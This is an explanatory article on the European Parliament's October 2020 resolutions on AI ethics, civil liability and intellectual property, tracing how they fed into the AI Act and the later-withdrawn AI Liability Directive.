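# The European Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on AI ethics, civil liability and intellectual property

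## What the Parliament adopted and what legal force it had

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU), adopted three resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). All three came from its Committee on Legal Affairs, which assigns each text to a member, called the rapporteur, who drafts it and negotiates changes. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), drafted the resolution on ethics. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the one on civil liability, the law that determines who must compensate whom for harm. Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of the liberal Renew Europe group, drafted the one on intellectual property. The ethics and liability resolutions were formal requests for legislation and the intellectual property resolution gave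 an opinion, so none of the three was itself a law.

The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) called for binding rules on how AI should serve people, with compulsory checks on high-risk systems. It passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called for operators of high-risk AI to pay for the harm it causes even when they have been careful. It passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020) mainly addressed who, if anyone, should own what AI helps to make. It passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions.

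### Who makes EU law

In most fields the Parliament cannot introduce a bill, so members who want a law have to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose it. A fact sheet by the European Parliament (2026) lists the few exceptions, such as the rules on the Parliament's own composition and on its committees of inquiry. Once the Commission has made a proposal, the Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, amend it and decide whether it becomes law.

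The ethics and liability resolutions request legislation under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Bischoff (2020) notes in *Time to give Parliament the right of initiative* that such a request needs a majority of the Parliament's "component members", so absent members count in effect as votes against. The Parliament had 705 seats in October 2020, so a request needed 353 votes. Both resolutions easily passed that threshold.

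In a 2016 agreement with the Parliament and the Council, the Commission undertook to reply to a request under Article 225 within three months and to say what it would do. According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, it must also present a proposal within a year or put one in its work programme for the following year. If it declines, it must give detailed reasons. The request therefore does not oblige the Commission to make a proposal.

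In July 2019, just after the Parliament elected her President of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen went further and promised to answer every such request with a proposal for a legislative act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020), the act would have to respect proportionality (no more regulation than the aim needs), subsidiarity (EU action only where national action falls short) and the EU's standards for good law-making. Her promise did not commit the Commission to proposing the text that the Parliament had drafted.

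Members had some reason to want more than a duty to reply, since *The European Parliament as legislator* rates the Commission's answers as poor in timing and substance. But Paulo Rangel, the member who later drafted the Parliament's report on its right of initiative, said that von der Leyen's Commission almost always reacted in time and gave AI as one example, according to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*. His report still asked for a treaty change that would let the Parliament propose laws itself, and members backed the report in June 2022 by 420 votes to 117.

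The ethics and liability texts were legislative-initiative resolutions under Article 225, marked INL in their procedure numbers. Each had a complete draft regulation attached, with recitals and articles. A regulation applies directly in every EU member state, unlike a directive, which sets goals that each state writes into its own law. The intellectual property text was an own-initiative resolution, marked INI. It had no draft law attached, and neither the duties under Article 225 nor von der Leyen's promise covered it.

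### From "electronic persons" to human responsibility

The Parliament had made a similar request on 16 February 2017, when it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, drafted by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist. The resolution became famous for asking the Commission to consider, as one of several long-term options, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then themselves owe compensation for damage they caused. Most of the resolution dealt with other matters. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020) describes it as primarily concerned with ethics, and the resolution's annex contained a code of conduct for robotics engineers.

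The Commission also began with ethics. In 2018 it set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In its report to the full European Parliament, García del Blanco's Legal Affairs Committee called such guidance "a good starting point" but said it could not ensure that developers and users act fairly. The committee argued that common principles work only where they are also law.

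By then the Commission was already considering similar rules. Its White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, a consultation document that comes before legislation, suggested specific obligations for high-risk applications and a voluntary label for the rest. The Commission published a separate report on safety and liability the same day. Neither document covered intellectual property, and Séjourné's resolution was largely a complaint about that omission.

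In its October 2020 liability resolution, the European Parliament dropped the earlier idea of treating AI systems as "electronic persons". It said there was no need to give AI legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity to own property, owe debts and appear in court, and companies have it as well as people. Members reasoned that harm done through an AI system is "nearly always" the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with it. Often nobody will be able to trace the harm back to one human decision, but the law can still give the victim someone to sue by holding liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk.

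Voss's first draft, which the European Parliament published in May 2020, said such harm was "always" the result of someone's action. The adopted resolution changed this to "nearly always", which concedes that there may be exceptions. It is hard to see how electronic personality would help in those cases, though, because a robot has no money unless its owner or an insurer provides some. The liability resolution drew on the same money more directly by asking that operators of high-risk AI carry insurance.

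The intellectual property resolution rejected legal personality for a different reason, as members feared that it would weaken human creators' motivation. That concern would remain even if every victim of an AI accident received full compensation.

### Three ways to make someone pay

The liability resolution depends on distinctions that national law drew long before AI.

Under fault-based liability, a person pays for harm only if they failed to take due care. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian while reading a message owes compensation, but one who was riding carefully and slipped on ice that nobody could have seen does not. Normally the pedestrian must prove that the cyclist was careless. A presumption of fault reverses the burden of proof, so the cyclist pays unless she can show that she took care.

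Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. In many countries the keeper of a dog must pay for a bite even if the fence was high and the gate locked. The usual justification is that the keeper chose to bring the risk into the neighbourhood. Many national laws treat cars and hazardous activities the same way, and Voss relied on the comparison with a car owner throughout.

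Product liability falls on the manufacturer. Suppose a new kettle has bad insulation and gives its buyer an electric shock. Under the Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985, the buyer has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. An engineer can usually settle both points in an afternoon. If the product is a system that learns from data and changes with each update, it may be very expensive or impossible to find out which code or input caused the damage.

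The Parliament wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, a presumption of fault for operators of other AI, and an updated Product Liability Directive for producers.

### What the economic assessments can show

If the Commission turns down a request under Article 225, it has to respond to the Parliament's analysis of "European added value", the benefit of member states acting together rather than alone. Quantifying that benefit is therefore useful to the Parliament, and its research service supplied figures for both requests in September 2020.

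Evas estimated that common EU action on AI ethics could add up to €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate came from a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. Modellers run it once without the policy, then change some inputs, run it again and compare the results. Here the changes were to labour demand, labour supply, product demand, investment and productivity. Their size came mainly from a small survey of experts on eight sectors, because hardly any historical data on the spread of AI existed.

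The model converted the experts' expectations into a GDP figure. It adds consistency by tracing how a change in one sector affects wages and prices elsewhere, but it cannot test whether the experts were right that common ethics rules would raise demand for AI. Evas acknowledged much of this. She named the lack of an established method and of an agreed definition of AI as constraints, and called the results "initial, indicative".

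Some details give further reason for caution. The largest proportional gain in output, 3.3 percent, was in arts, entertainment and recreation, which was not among the eight sectors surveyed. Employment in construction rose by up to 9.3 percent, and it is not obvious why rules on AI ethics would cause that. The headline figure was also at the high end. The research paper behind the assessment, *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Pankowska, 2020), gives a range of €221 billion to €299 billion.

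*EPRS’s New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI* reports that common liability rules would add €54.8 billion by 2030 through more research and development, and about €498.3 billion once broader effects were included. Nearly nine tenths of the larger figure therefore depends on what is counted as a broader effect. A 2019 European Parliamentary Research Service study for the same committee, on liability and insurance for robots, found a gain of only 0.04 percent of EU GDP by 2030, or about €6 billion on an economy of roughly €14 trillion. The studies differ in scope and method, but such a large gap suggests that the estimates depend mostly on their assumptions.

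Evas compared common EU action with separate national action and deliberately left aside what the ethics rules should contain. The €294.9 billion figure therefore supports having one set of rules instead of 27, but it isn't evidence that García del Blanco's rules were the right ones.

### From the drafts to the vote

The rapporteurs' drafts came out in late April and early May 2020, and the committee first debated them on 12 May. Most groups liked the idea of reserving the heaviest duties for the riskiest systems, but they disagreed over who should supervise. García del Blanco had proposed a new European Agency for Artificial Intelligence, which would set common criteria for national authorities to apply. The EPP, Renew Europe and two groups further to the right questioned the idea, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European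 Parliament*. García del Blanco said he would give up the agency only if it had no added value, not merely to save money.

Voss was among the opponents of an agency. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists his amendment to delete the recital calling for one. The compromise left the Commission to find "an appropriate solution" for coordination at EU level. It kept the national supervisory authorities and a European certificate of ethical compliance.

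Members also criticised Voss's draft, whose definitions, including that of high-risk AI, did not match those in the ethics draft. Tiemo Wölken of the S&D objected to placing responsibility only on "deployers", Voss's term at the time for those who decide to use a system. The final text replaced "deployer" with "operator", which also covered companies that provide ongoing back-end support for a system. It also lowered the maximum compensation for a death from €10 million to €2 million.

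Parltrack counts 1,489 amendments on the ethics file, including those to the opinions of other committees, and 588 on liability. After a final round of compromises, the Legal Affairs Committee voted on 1 October. The European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative* gives the results: 20 to 0 with 4 abstentions on ethics, 23 to 0 with 1 abstention on liability, and 19 to 3 with 2 abstentions on intellectual property. Three of the four who abstained on ethics belonged to the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, and the fourth, Manon Aubry, to the Left. The full chamber debated the reports on 19 October and voted the next day.

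The Commission had already said that it would legislate before the Parliament voted. Its work programme had announced a law on the safety, liability, fundamental rights and data aspects of AI. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reported that Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders had confirmed on 14 October, six days before the vote, that a proposal would come as early as 2021. The Parliament could still hope to influence the law's content.

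## The ethics resolution: which AI is high-risk and what duties follow

García del Blanco's draft regulation covered all AI systems developed, deployed or used in the EU, even if only one component was located there. For most systems, it added little to the existing duty to respect EU law, human dignity and other fundamental rights. Its detailed duties applied only to high-risk AI, so the regulation's effect depended on how it defined "high-risk".

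The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) contains the committee's version. Parliament's adopted text, published in Romanian as *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020), has the same 24 articles and the same annex. It mainly corrected cross-references between articles. The committee's Article 16, for example, referred to an "Article 7bis" that did not exist. Some errors remain, at least in Romanian, where Article 20 still points to Article 8 for risk criteria that are in Article 14.

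### The definition and the list

The draft defined high risk as a significant risk that AI will cause injury or harm to individuals or society in breach of the fundamental rights and safety rules in EU law. Whoever assessed a system had to consider its specific use, its sector and how severe the harm could be. Besides physical injury, harm included the loss of a job or an educational opportunity, undue limits on free expression and loss of privacy. Severity depended on the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage and the effect on society as a whole.

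An annex then narrowed the class with an "exhaustive and cumulative" list, under which AI counted as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were listed. The eight sectors were employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, defence and security, finance, and parts of the public sector such as border control and the courts. The fourteen uses included recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment, automated driving and autonomous military systems.

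A program that ranks job applicants for a bank is high-risk under the ethics resolution's definition because employment is a listed sector, recruitment is a listed use, and the program could cause serious harm. If it marks down women, rejected applicants lose a job opportunity and the bank breaches equal treatment law.

Other cases are less clear, partly because the list is imprecise. It is supposed to be exhaustive, but one entry reads "Trading, brokering, taxation, etc." Political campaigning is a listed use, but a party's software for targeting voters belongs to none of the eight sectors. On a strict reading, that software would not be high-risk, although the drafters clearly meant to include it.

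A general chatbot is even harder to classify because its developer didn't build it for a particular sector. If a recruiter pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the best five, that use is recruitment in the employment sector, so the recruiter is using high-risk AI. It is unclear whether the developer, who may not know about this use, then has the duties that only a developer can fulfil, such as documenting how the system was built. If so, nearly every chatbot would be high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring. Parliament adopted the resolution two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the AI Act proposal of April 2021 had the same gap. The final AI Act closed that gap with separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including some on copyright.

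The Commission could have corrected the list through delegated acts, which it adopts alone and which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. They would have had three months to object.

### What the duties would have required

Article 7 required "full human oversight at any time" and a way for people to regain full control, if necessary by halting the system. The bank can easily comply, since someone can review the ranking and switch the program off. For an automated car on a motorway, the requirement could mean that someone must always be ready to take over, which removes much of the reason for automating it. The recitals set a lower standard of at least a fail-safe shutdown or a return to an earlier, safe state.

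The safety rules in Article 8 covered cybersecurity, a fall-back plan, and reliable and accurate performance. If occasional errors were unavoidable, the system had to indicate how likely they were. Users had to know that they were dealing with AI, and the authorities had to be able to audit the documentation. Where strictly necessary, developers and deployers would also have had to hand over source code and data.

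All operations also had to be reproducible and the system had to be "easily explainable", two requirements that look difficult for systems that learn from data to meet. Members conceded elsewhere in the resolution that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result. The recitals ease the second requirement by tying the degree of explanation needed to the context and the consequences of an error. An explanation would be good enough if the person affected could use it to challenge the decision.

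Article 9 required high-risk AI to be unbiased and prohibited discrimination on many grounds, including economic status, education and criminal record. This would have been a problem for lenders, who routinely treat applicants differently according to their finances. The draft allowed different treatment for an objective and legitimate aim if no milder alternative existed. The aims listed in its recitals include public safety, health, crime prevention and the objective requirements of a profession. An employer could therefore require a medical degree when hiring a doctor. The recitals don't mention a bank's interest in being repaid, though a court might well have accepted it as a legitimate aim.

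Article 10, on social responsibility, prohibited interfering in elections and contributing to disinformation, and required respect for workers' rights and intellectual property. It also required high-risk AI to promote "quality education and digital literacy". Read literally, that requirement would apply to a company running AI-controlled traffic lights. These are reasonable aims for public policy, but it is hard to see how an inspector would test a product against them.

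Article 11 would have required national authorities to assess each high-risk system's use of energy and natural resources, its waste and its carbon footprint, and to ensure that the environmental damage was reduced. Because the duty depended on the high-risk list, it would have covered a small program for sorting CVs but not a very large model with no listed use.

Article 13 gave people and companies a right to seek redress for harm from high-risk AI that breached EU law and the regulation. It did not specify a court, a procedure or any amounts. The resolution itself asked member states to provide affordable procedures and an impartial human review of complaints, with the national authority as a possible first point of contact. The rules on liability were to cover compensation.

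### Assessment and certificate

Each member state would have appointed an independent authority to apply these rules. The authority would have decided whether a system was high-risk, taking into account any self-assessment by the developer or deployer. It would have checked high-risk systems against Articles 6 to 12, issued a European certificate of ethical compliance to those that passed, and continued to monitor them. Developers of other AI could have applied for a certificate voluntarily.

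Under García del Blanco's first draft, the proposed European AI agency would have developed the certificate's criteria. A committee amendment listed by Parltrack replaced the agency with the Commission, and the final text left the application process to the Commission or another EU body.

The draft regulation left the certificate's legal effect vague. Members suggested requiring the certificate for sales of high-risk AI to public bodies, and wanted schools to aim for certified systems. But no article prohibited selling a high-risk system without a certificate, and none set a fine. Member states would have had to take "all measures necessary" to apply the rules, so penalties could have differed from country to country, which is the fragmentation the regulation was supposed to prevent.

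The workload would also have been heavy, because national authorities would have examined every recruitment program, loan-scoring model and exam-grading tool on the EU market. In 2020, few officials anywhere had experience auditing such systems. The advantage was that companies would not have approved the systems they sold.

### Facial recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by bodily features, usually the face. Article 12 allowed only public authorities to use it in public areas, and only for "substantial public interest purposes", a test already used in EU data protection law. The authorities had to disclose the use, keep it proportionate, and limit it to specific aims, places and times. The recitals mentioned the security of individuals and national emergencies, and expressly excluded the protection of property.

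Police could therefore have used the system to search a railway station for a kidnapped child, provided they disclosed this. A supermarket could not have scanned customers' faces for known shoplifters, because it is a private company protecting property.

However, the drafting is flawed. Article 12 belongs to the chapter that applies only to high-risk AI, and the annex lists neither biometric identification among its fourteen uses nor retail among its sectors. Read strictly, the rule would not have covered the supermarket. A court could have held that a specific rule on biometrics must have some effect, but members left that for the courts to work out.

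Some members wanted to go further. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, proposed banning AI for mass surveillance and the use of biometric technology by private actors in public spaces, as Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2012(INL)* records. Article 12 partly met his second demand, but the committee's text did not ban mass surveillance.

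In the full chamber, the Left group (GUE/NGL) proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in public open spaces until its risks had been eliminated. Members rejected it, according to Agence Europe. GUE/NGL's *AI* (2020), an explainer published the same month, argued that the technology threatens privacy and dignity. It also cited a US test in which most systems produced false matches for Asian and African American faces, and warned that such errors can lead to wrongful arrests. The two arguments support different policies. Better software could fix the errors, so they support a moratorium until it is available. But a perfectly accurate system would threaten privacy even more, which is a reason for a permanent ban.

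Parliament soon moved towards the Left's position. In January 2021 it voted 364 to 274 for a resolution inviting the Commission to consider a moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*. In October 2021 it called for a ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, including by face, gait and voice, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces*. Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces* gives the vote as 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions.

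### How the AI Act proposal differed

The Commission published the AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021, six months after the ethics resolution. Both texts put the heaviest duties on high-risk AI and required human oversight, accuracy, documentation and transparency, but they differed on most other points.

| | Ethics resolution's draft regulation | AI Act proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Sector and use both on a list, with a significant risk of harm | Specific uses listed in eight areas, plus AI in products that already need outside safety checks |
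| Who checks it | A national authority | The provider itself for most listed uses |
| Outright prohibitions | None, apart from the limits on biometric identification | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and most real-time biometric identification by police |
| Environment | Compulsory assessment | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Redress | A right to seek redress | No new right for individuals |
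| Military AI | Included | Excluded |
| Fines | None specified | Up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

The Commission's list was easier to apply because it described each use in a sentence, such as screening job applications or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Nobody had to match a sector with a use from a separate column. The bank's recruitment program was high-risk under both texts, but the voter-targeting software was not on the Commission's list.

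Self-assessment was the largest practical change. A provider would check its own system against the requirements, declare that it complied and attach the CE mark, which already appears on toys and kettles in the EU. The Commission reasoned that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce and that authorities could act later against systems that broke the rules. This CE mark gives buyers less assurance than the Parliament's certificate because it relies on the seller's own declaration, but the rules behind it include fines, which the Parliament's draft lacked.

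The Commission was stricter with the police on facial recognition than the Parliament had been in October 2020. It prohibited real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding victims of crime and missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious cases. Each use needed prior approval from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. The prohibition did not apply to private companies, which Article 12 had treated more strictly, but they were still subject to data protection law and their systems counted as high-risk.

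### What returned in the AI Act

When the Parliament amended the AI Act proposal, it restored some of its earlier demands that the proposal had left out. The clearest example is the fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom an AI system might harm and how, which an organisation makes before using the system. The ethics resolution had asked public authorities to carry one out before deploying high-risk AI for decisions that significantly affect citizens' rights. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included this duty, along with firm limits on live facial recognition.

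Article 27 of the AI Act now requires the assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A town hall using AI to decide on housing benefit would have to describe who is affected, what could go wrong, who supervises the system and where people can complain.

Redress returned in a weaker form. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, and people seriously affected by a decision based on high-risk AI can ask for an explanation, but neither right brings compensation. The environmental duties remained largely voluntary, although developers of general-purpose models must document their energy consumption. The ban on real-time identification by police kept its exceptions, so the Parliament did not get the complete ban it had wanted since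 2021.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers will apply from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, more than six years after the Parliament first asked for an impact assessment, the AI Act therefore does not yet require the town hall to make one.

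### Influence or a common source

The Commission's explanatory memorandum to the AI Act proposal cites the ethics resolution and presents the proposal as taking it into account, in line with von der Leyen's 2019 promise. The Act's recitals state that the Parliament specifically requested the protection of ethical principles. The accompanying footnote, which an online edition of the law reproduces under *Recital (5)*, names the resolution.

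This shows that the Commission regarded the proposal as its answer to the Parliament, but not that the Parliament's request changed the proposal. Von der Leyen's promise gave the Commission a reason to cite the resolution whatever the proposal contained.

Another explanation for the resemblances is that both texts drew on the White Paper. The White Paper had already defined AI as high-risk when it was both used in a listed sector and used in a risky way. Its examples of sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, migration, border controls and the judiciary. The Parliament's annex lists the same sectors in the same order. The White Paper also proposed human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and checks before a system goes on sale, and its voluntary label for other AI resembles the Parliament's voluntary certificate. Members themselves described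 the law they wanted as a follow-up to the White Paper.

The Parliament's influence is more fairly judged by its proposals that went beyond the White Paper: the compulsory environmental assessment, the certificate from a public authority, the duties on elections and education, and the coverage of military systems. None of these became a binding requirement in the AI Act proposal. The Commission also dropped its own combined test of sector and use after the Parliament had endorsed it. On this evidence, the resolution had little effect on the proposal's detailed rules. The large majority behind it may have assured the Commission that a binding law would pass, but the Commission had decided to legislate before the vote.

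The impact assessment is the best candidate for a lasting contribution by the resolution, since it was missing from the proposal and the Parliament added it to the law. But the Commission's expert group had already recommended such assessments in its guidelines, and the Parliament made them compulsory through its power to amend bills, which it would have had even without a request under Article 225.

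## The liability resolution: who pays when an AI system does harm

García del Blanco left the question of compensation to Voss, who thought victims could already sue the producer of a faulty system under the Product Liability Directive and a hacker who tampered with a system under national fault-based law. He saw a gap in the law on claims against whoever puts the system to use.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. She has no contract with the company running it, and she would have to prove the company was careless even though the robot chose its own path. The European Parliament accepted Voss's proposal to treat the company like the owner of a car. Both control something that endangers other people, so both should pay when it causes harm. The company is also often the first party the victim can identify.

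### Who counts as an operator

The draft regulation distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of using an AI system and benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, which also gives it some control over that risk. If a taxi firm runs self-driving cars, the firm is the frontend operator and its passengers are not operators. A software company that sends the cars new maps and adjusts how they drive is the backend operator.

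Voss's first draft had left backend operators to product liability. Members extended the resolution's liability rules to them, but only where the 1985 Product Liability Directive did not already cover them, because a software company may control more of the risk than, for example, the taxi firm using its system. It was unclear which backend operators the directive covered, since it dealt with movable goods and lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to software.

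### Two tracks

The draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. It defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. According to its recitals, harm is random when nobody can know in advance who will be affected, as when a machine might injure people on a public square. Harm to a patient during an operation is not random in this sense, because the hospital knows who the patient is and the patient has normally agreed to the operation.

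The ethics resolution instead based its definition of high risk on breaches of fundamental rights and safety rules, and its high-risk list included medical treatment. A surgical robot could therefore be high-risk under the ethics resolution but not under the liability resolution, although the same committee prepared both.

| | Listed high-risk AI | All other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault-based liability with a presumption of fault |
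| Insurance | Compulsory | No new duty |
| Operator's defences | Force majeure | Force majeure, proof of due care, or activation without the operator's knowledge despite all reasonable precautions |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property damage or economic loss | Set by national law |
| Time limit for claims | 30 years for death or injury; for other losses, 10 years from the loss or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first | Set by national law |

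Force majeure means an outside event beyond anyone's control, such as an earthquake. The economic loss in the table covers only loss that results from significant harm to someone's personal interests, and the victim has to prove the amount. On both tracks, a victim's own carelessness would have reduced the award, and operators could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously or by excluding it in a contract.

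To prove due care, an operator of ordinary AI would have to show that it chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. A hotel with a cleaning robot could prove this with good records. But if a hacker made the robot injure a guest and the police never found the hacker, the hotel would have to pay even if its records were perfect, so fault-based liability would come close to strict liability in that case.

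Insurance was meant to ensure that operators of high-risk AI could pay for harm. Voss's first draft relied on the market to develop suitable policies, but the adopted resolution warned that insurers had little data on AI accidents and might charge too much. It asked the Commission to work with insurers but, like Voss, rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

### A worked example

If the Commission had listed self-driving vehicles as high-risk and a taxi firm's self-driving car injured three pedestrians, the firm would be liable even if it had maintained the car perfectly. The pedestrians' losses in this example are €1.5 million, €1 million and €0.5 million.

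The losses total €3 million, but Article 5(2) limits the combined compensation to €2 million and reduces each award in proportion. Each pedestrian therefore receives two thirds of their loss: €1 million, about €667,000 and about €333,000.

The operators are jointly and severally liable, so the victims can demand the full €2 million from either of them. If the taxi firm pays, it can recover part of the money from the software company according to how much control each had over the risk. A software company with a quarter of the control would owe €0.5 million, and the taxi firm would bear the other €1.5 million. The draft regulation gave no method for measuring control, so the two companies would probably argue about their shares. If the software company is bankrupt, the taxi firm bears the whole amount.

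The pedestrians are still €1 million short. They could sue the car's producer if they can prove a defect. It is less clear whether they could also sue the taxi firm for negligence, because the draft regulation did not list ordinary negligence claims among those it expressly preserved.

This result conflicts with the resolution's principle that victims should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm. The EU's 2009 directive on motor insurance, which the resolution cites, set minimum cover for personal injury at €1 million per victim or €5 million per claim. In a country that chose the €5 million minimum, the insurance on an ordinary car would have fully compensated all three pedestrians.

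### Problems in the draft

The list of high-risk AI in the adopted annex was blank. Voss's first draft had named five kinds: drones, vehicles that drive themselves without human attention, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and machines that clean public places. Until the Commission filled in the list, no operator would have been strictly liable or had to buy the new insurance. The Parliament was asking for a proposal, so the Commission would have had to write its own list anyway, but by leaving the annex blank, members avoided the hardest political choice in the file.

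The definition would also have restricted what the Commission could add. The bank's recruitment program, which is high-risk under the ethics resolution, fits it badly. Everyone the program might harm has applied for a job, so the bank knows who they are. If the program marks down women, the harm follows a pattern, so it is hardly random. A rejected applicant would also have to prove a financial loss from a job she might not have got. Yet the recitals list biased recruitment as an example of severe harm, and under them whoever assesses a system should consider fundamental rights. Voss explained his first draft by saying that anti-discrimination law handles such cases better. Leaving them to that law is reasonable, but the adopted recitals suggest that some members wanted more.

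The cap on compensation is ambiguous. Under Article 5(2), everyone harmed by the same operation of a system shares it, but according to recital 16 the amount is low because it covers the harm of "a single person". Voss had originally proposed a combined limit of €10 million for all victims of an accident. Members rewrote the recital and Article 5(1) to refer to one affected person but kept the sharing rule, so they may have meant to allow each victim up to €2 million. In that case the three pedestrians would receive their full €3 million, and the software company's quarter would rise to €750,000. Article 6 adds to the confusion by applying the €1 million property cap to non-fatal injuries.

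Paragraph 21 of the resolution would have made operators strictly liable for a system that the Commission had not yet assessed if it repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven serious incident. The articles of the draft regulation contain no such rule. Under Article 8, liability for an unlisted system remains fault-based however many people the system injures. Adding the rule would have created another problem, because operators would be strictly liable for accidents they had no duty to insure against. The recitals suggested that member states could set up special funds for these cases.

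### Whether there should be two tracks at all

Antunes (2021), in *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial*, argued that the comparison with cars undermines the split between high-risk and other AI. Traffic law makes the keeper of a small car in the countryside strictly liable, just like the keeper of a large van in a city, although the van is more dangerous. Similarly, the 1985 product liability directive covered nearly all movable goods, regardless of how dangerous they were. Antunes also pointed out that AI systems in general depend on outside data and are exposed to cyberattacks. If those features justify strict liability for some systems, he saw no good reason to exempt the rest.

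The Parliament mainly argued that strict liability for all AI would be disproportionate, because most AI performs trivial tasks and small companies might not be able to afford it. Antunes replied that this put the interests of a new industry ahead of those of its victims. He added that highly autonomous systems were still very rare, according to the resolution itself, so most victims would have had to claim under the fault-based rules.

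His comparison with cars is weaker than he suggests. Traffic law treats all cars alike, but in many countries it doesn't extend strict liability to bicycles. Legislators pick out a dangerous class and apply one rule within it. A spam filter is not obviously in the same class as a self-driving taxi, so two tracks are defensible. The weakness of the Parliament's version is that it left the annex blank and so drew no line between them.

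### The Commission's narrower proposal

The European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) acknowledged the Parliament's request but did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance. It would have left fault-based liability to national law and made two changes to how victims prove their claims.

The first was disclosure. A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, as the AI Act defines the term, if the victim made a plausible case that the system had caused the damage. According to EUbusiness, this would help if, for example, an operator of delivery drones ignored the instructions for use or a provider broke the requirements for AI recruitment services. EU Law Analysis (2023) notes that disclosure had to be proportionate. If the company refused, the court would presume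 that the company had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

The second was a presumption of causation. If a victim showed that someone had breached a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI system, the court could presume the link between them. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that something else caused the damage.

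Under the Commission's proposal, a woman whom the bank's program ranked last could have asked for records of how its developer tested it. If the developer had skipped the checks for bias that the AI Act requires, the court could have presumed that this failure affected her ranking. She would still have had to prove that the ranking caused her loss. The proposal offered her more help than the Parliament's draft because it covered any type of damage that national law compensates and set no cap.

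The three pedestrians would have been worse off under the Commission's proposal than under the Parliament's strict track. On the strict track, they would have had to prove only that the car caused their injuries and what those injuries cost them, while the Commission's proposal would also have required them to establish that someone was at fault. If everyone had been careful, they could have relied only on national traffic law or product liability.

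The Commission took what it called a "staged approach", starting with the least intrusive tool. It rejected even a general reversal of the burden of proof, which the Parliament wanted for ordinary AI, because greater liability might discourage companies from developing and using AI. A later review would consider strict liability "as requested by the European Parliament", probably together with compulsory insurance. The Commission expected its proposal to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value, far less than the €54.8 billion that the Parliament's research service had estimated for common liability rules in 2020.

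### Withdrawal and calls for revival

The Parliament appointed Voss to lead its work on the proposal, but members suspended that work until they had finished the AI Act. When they resumed it in 2024, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended a broader regulation on liability for software in general, with both strict and fault-based rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, Voss planned to publish his draft report in June 2025.

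In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes its reason as "No foreseeable agreement". Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). He also rightly rejected the argument that the AI Act had made the directive unnecessary. The Act tries to prevent harm but gives victims no right to compensation.

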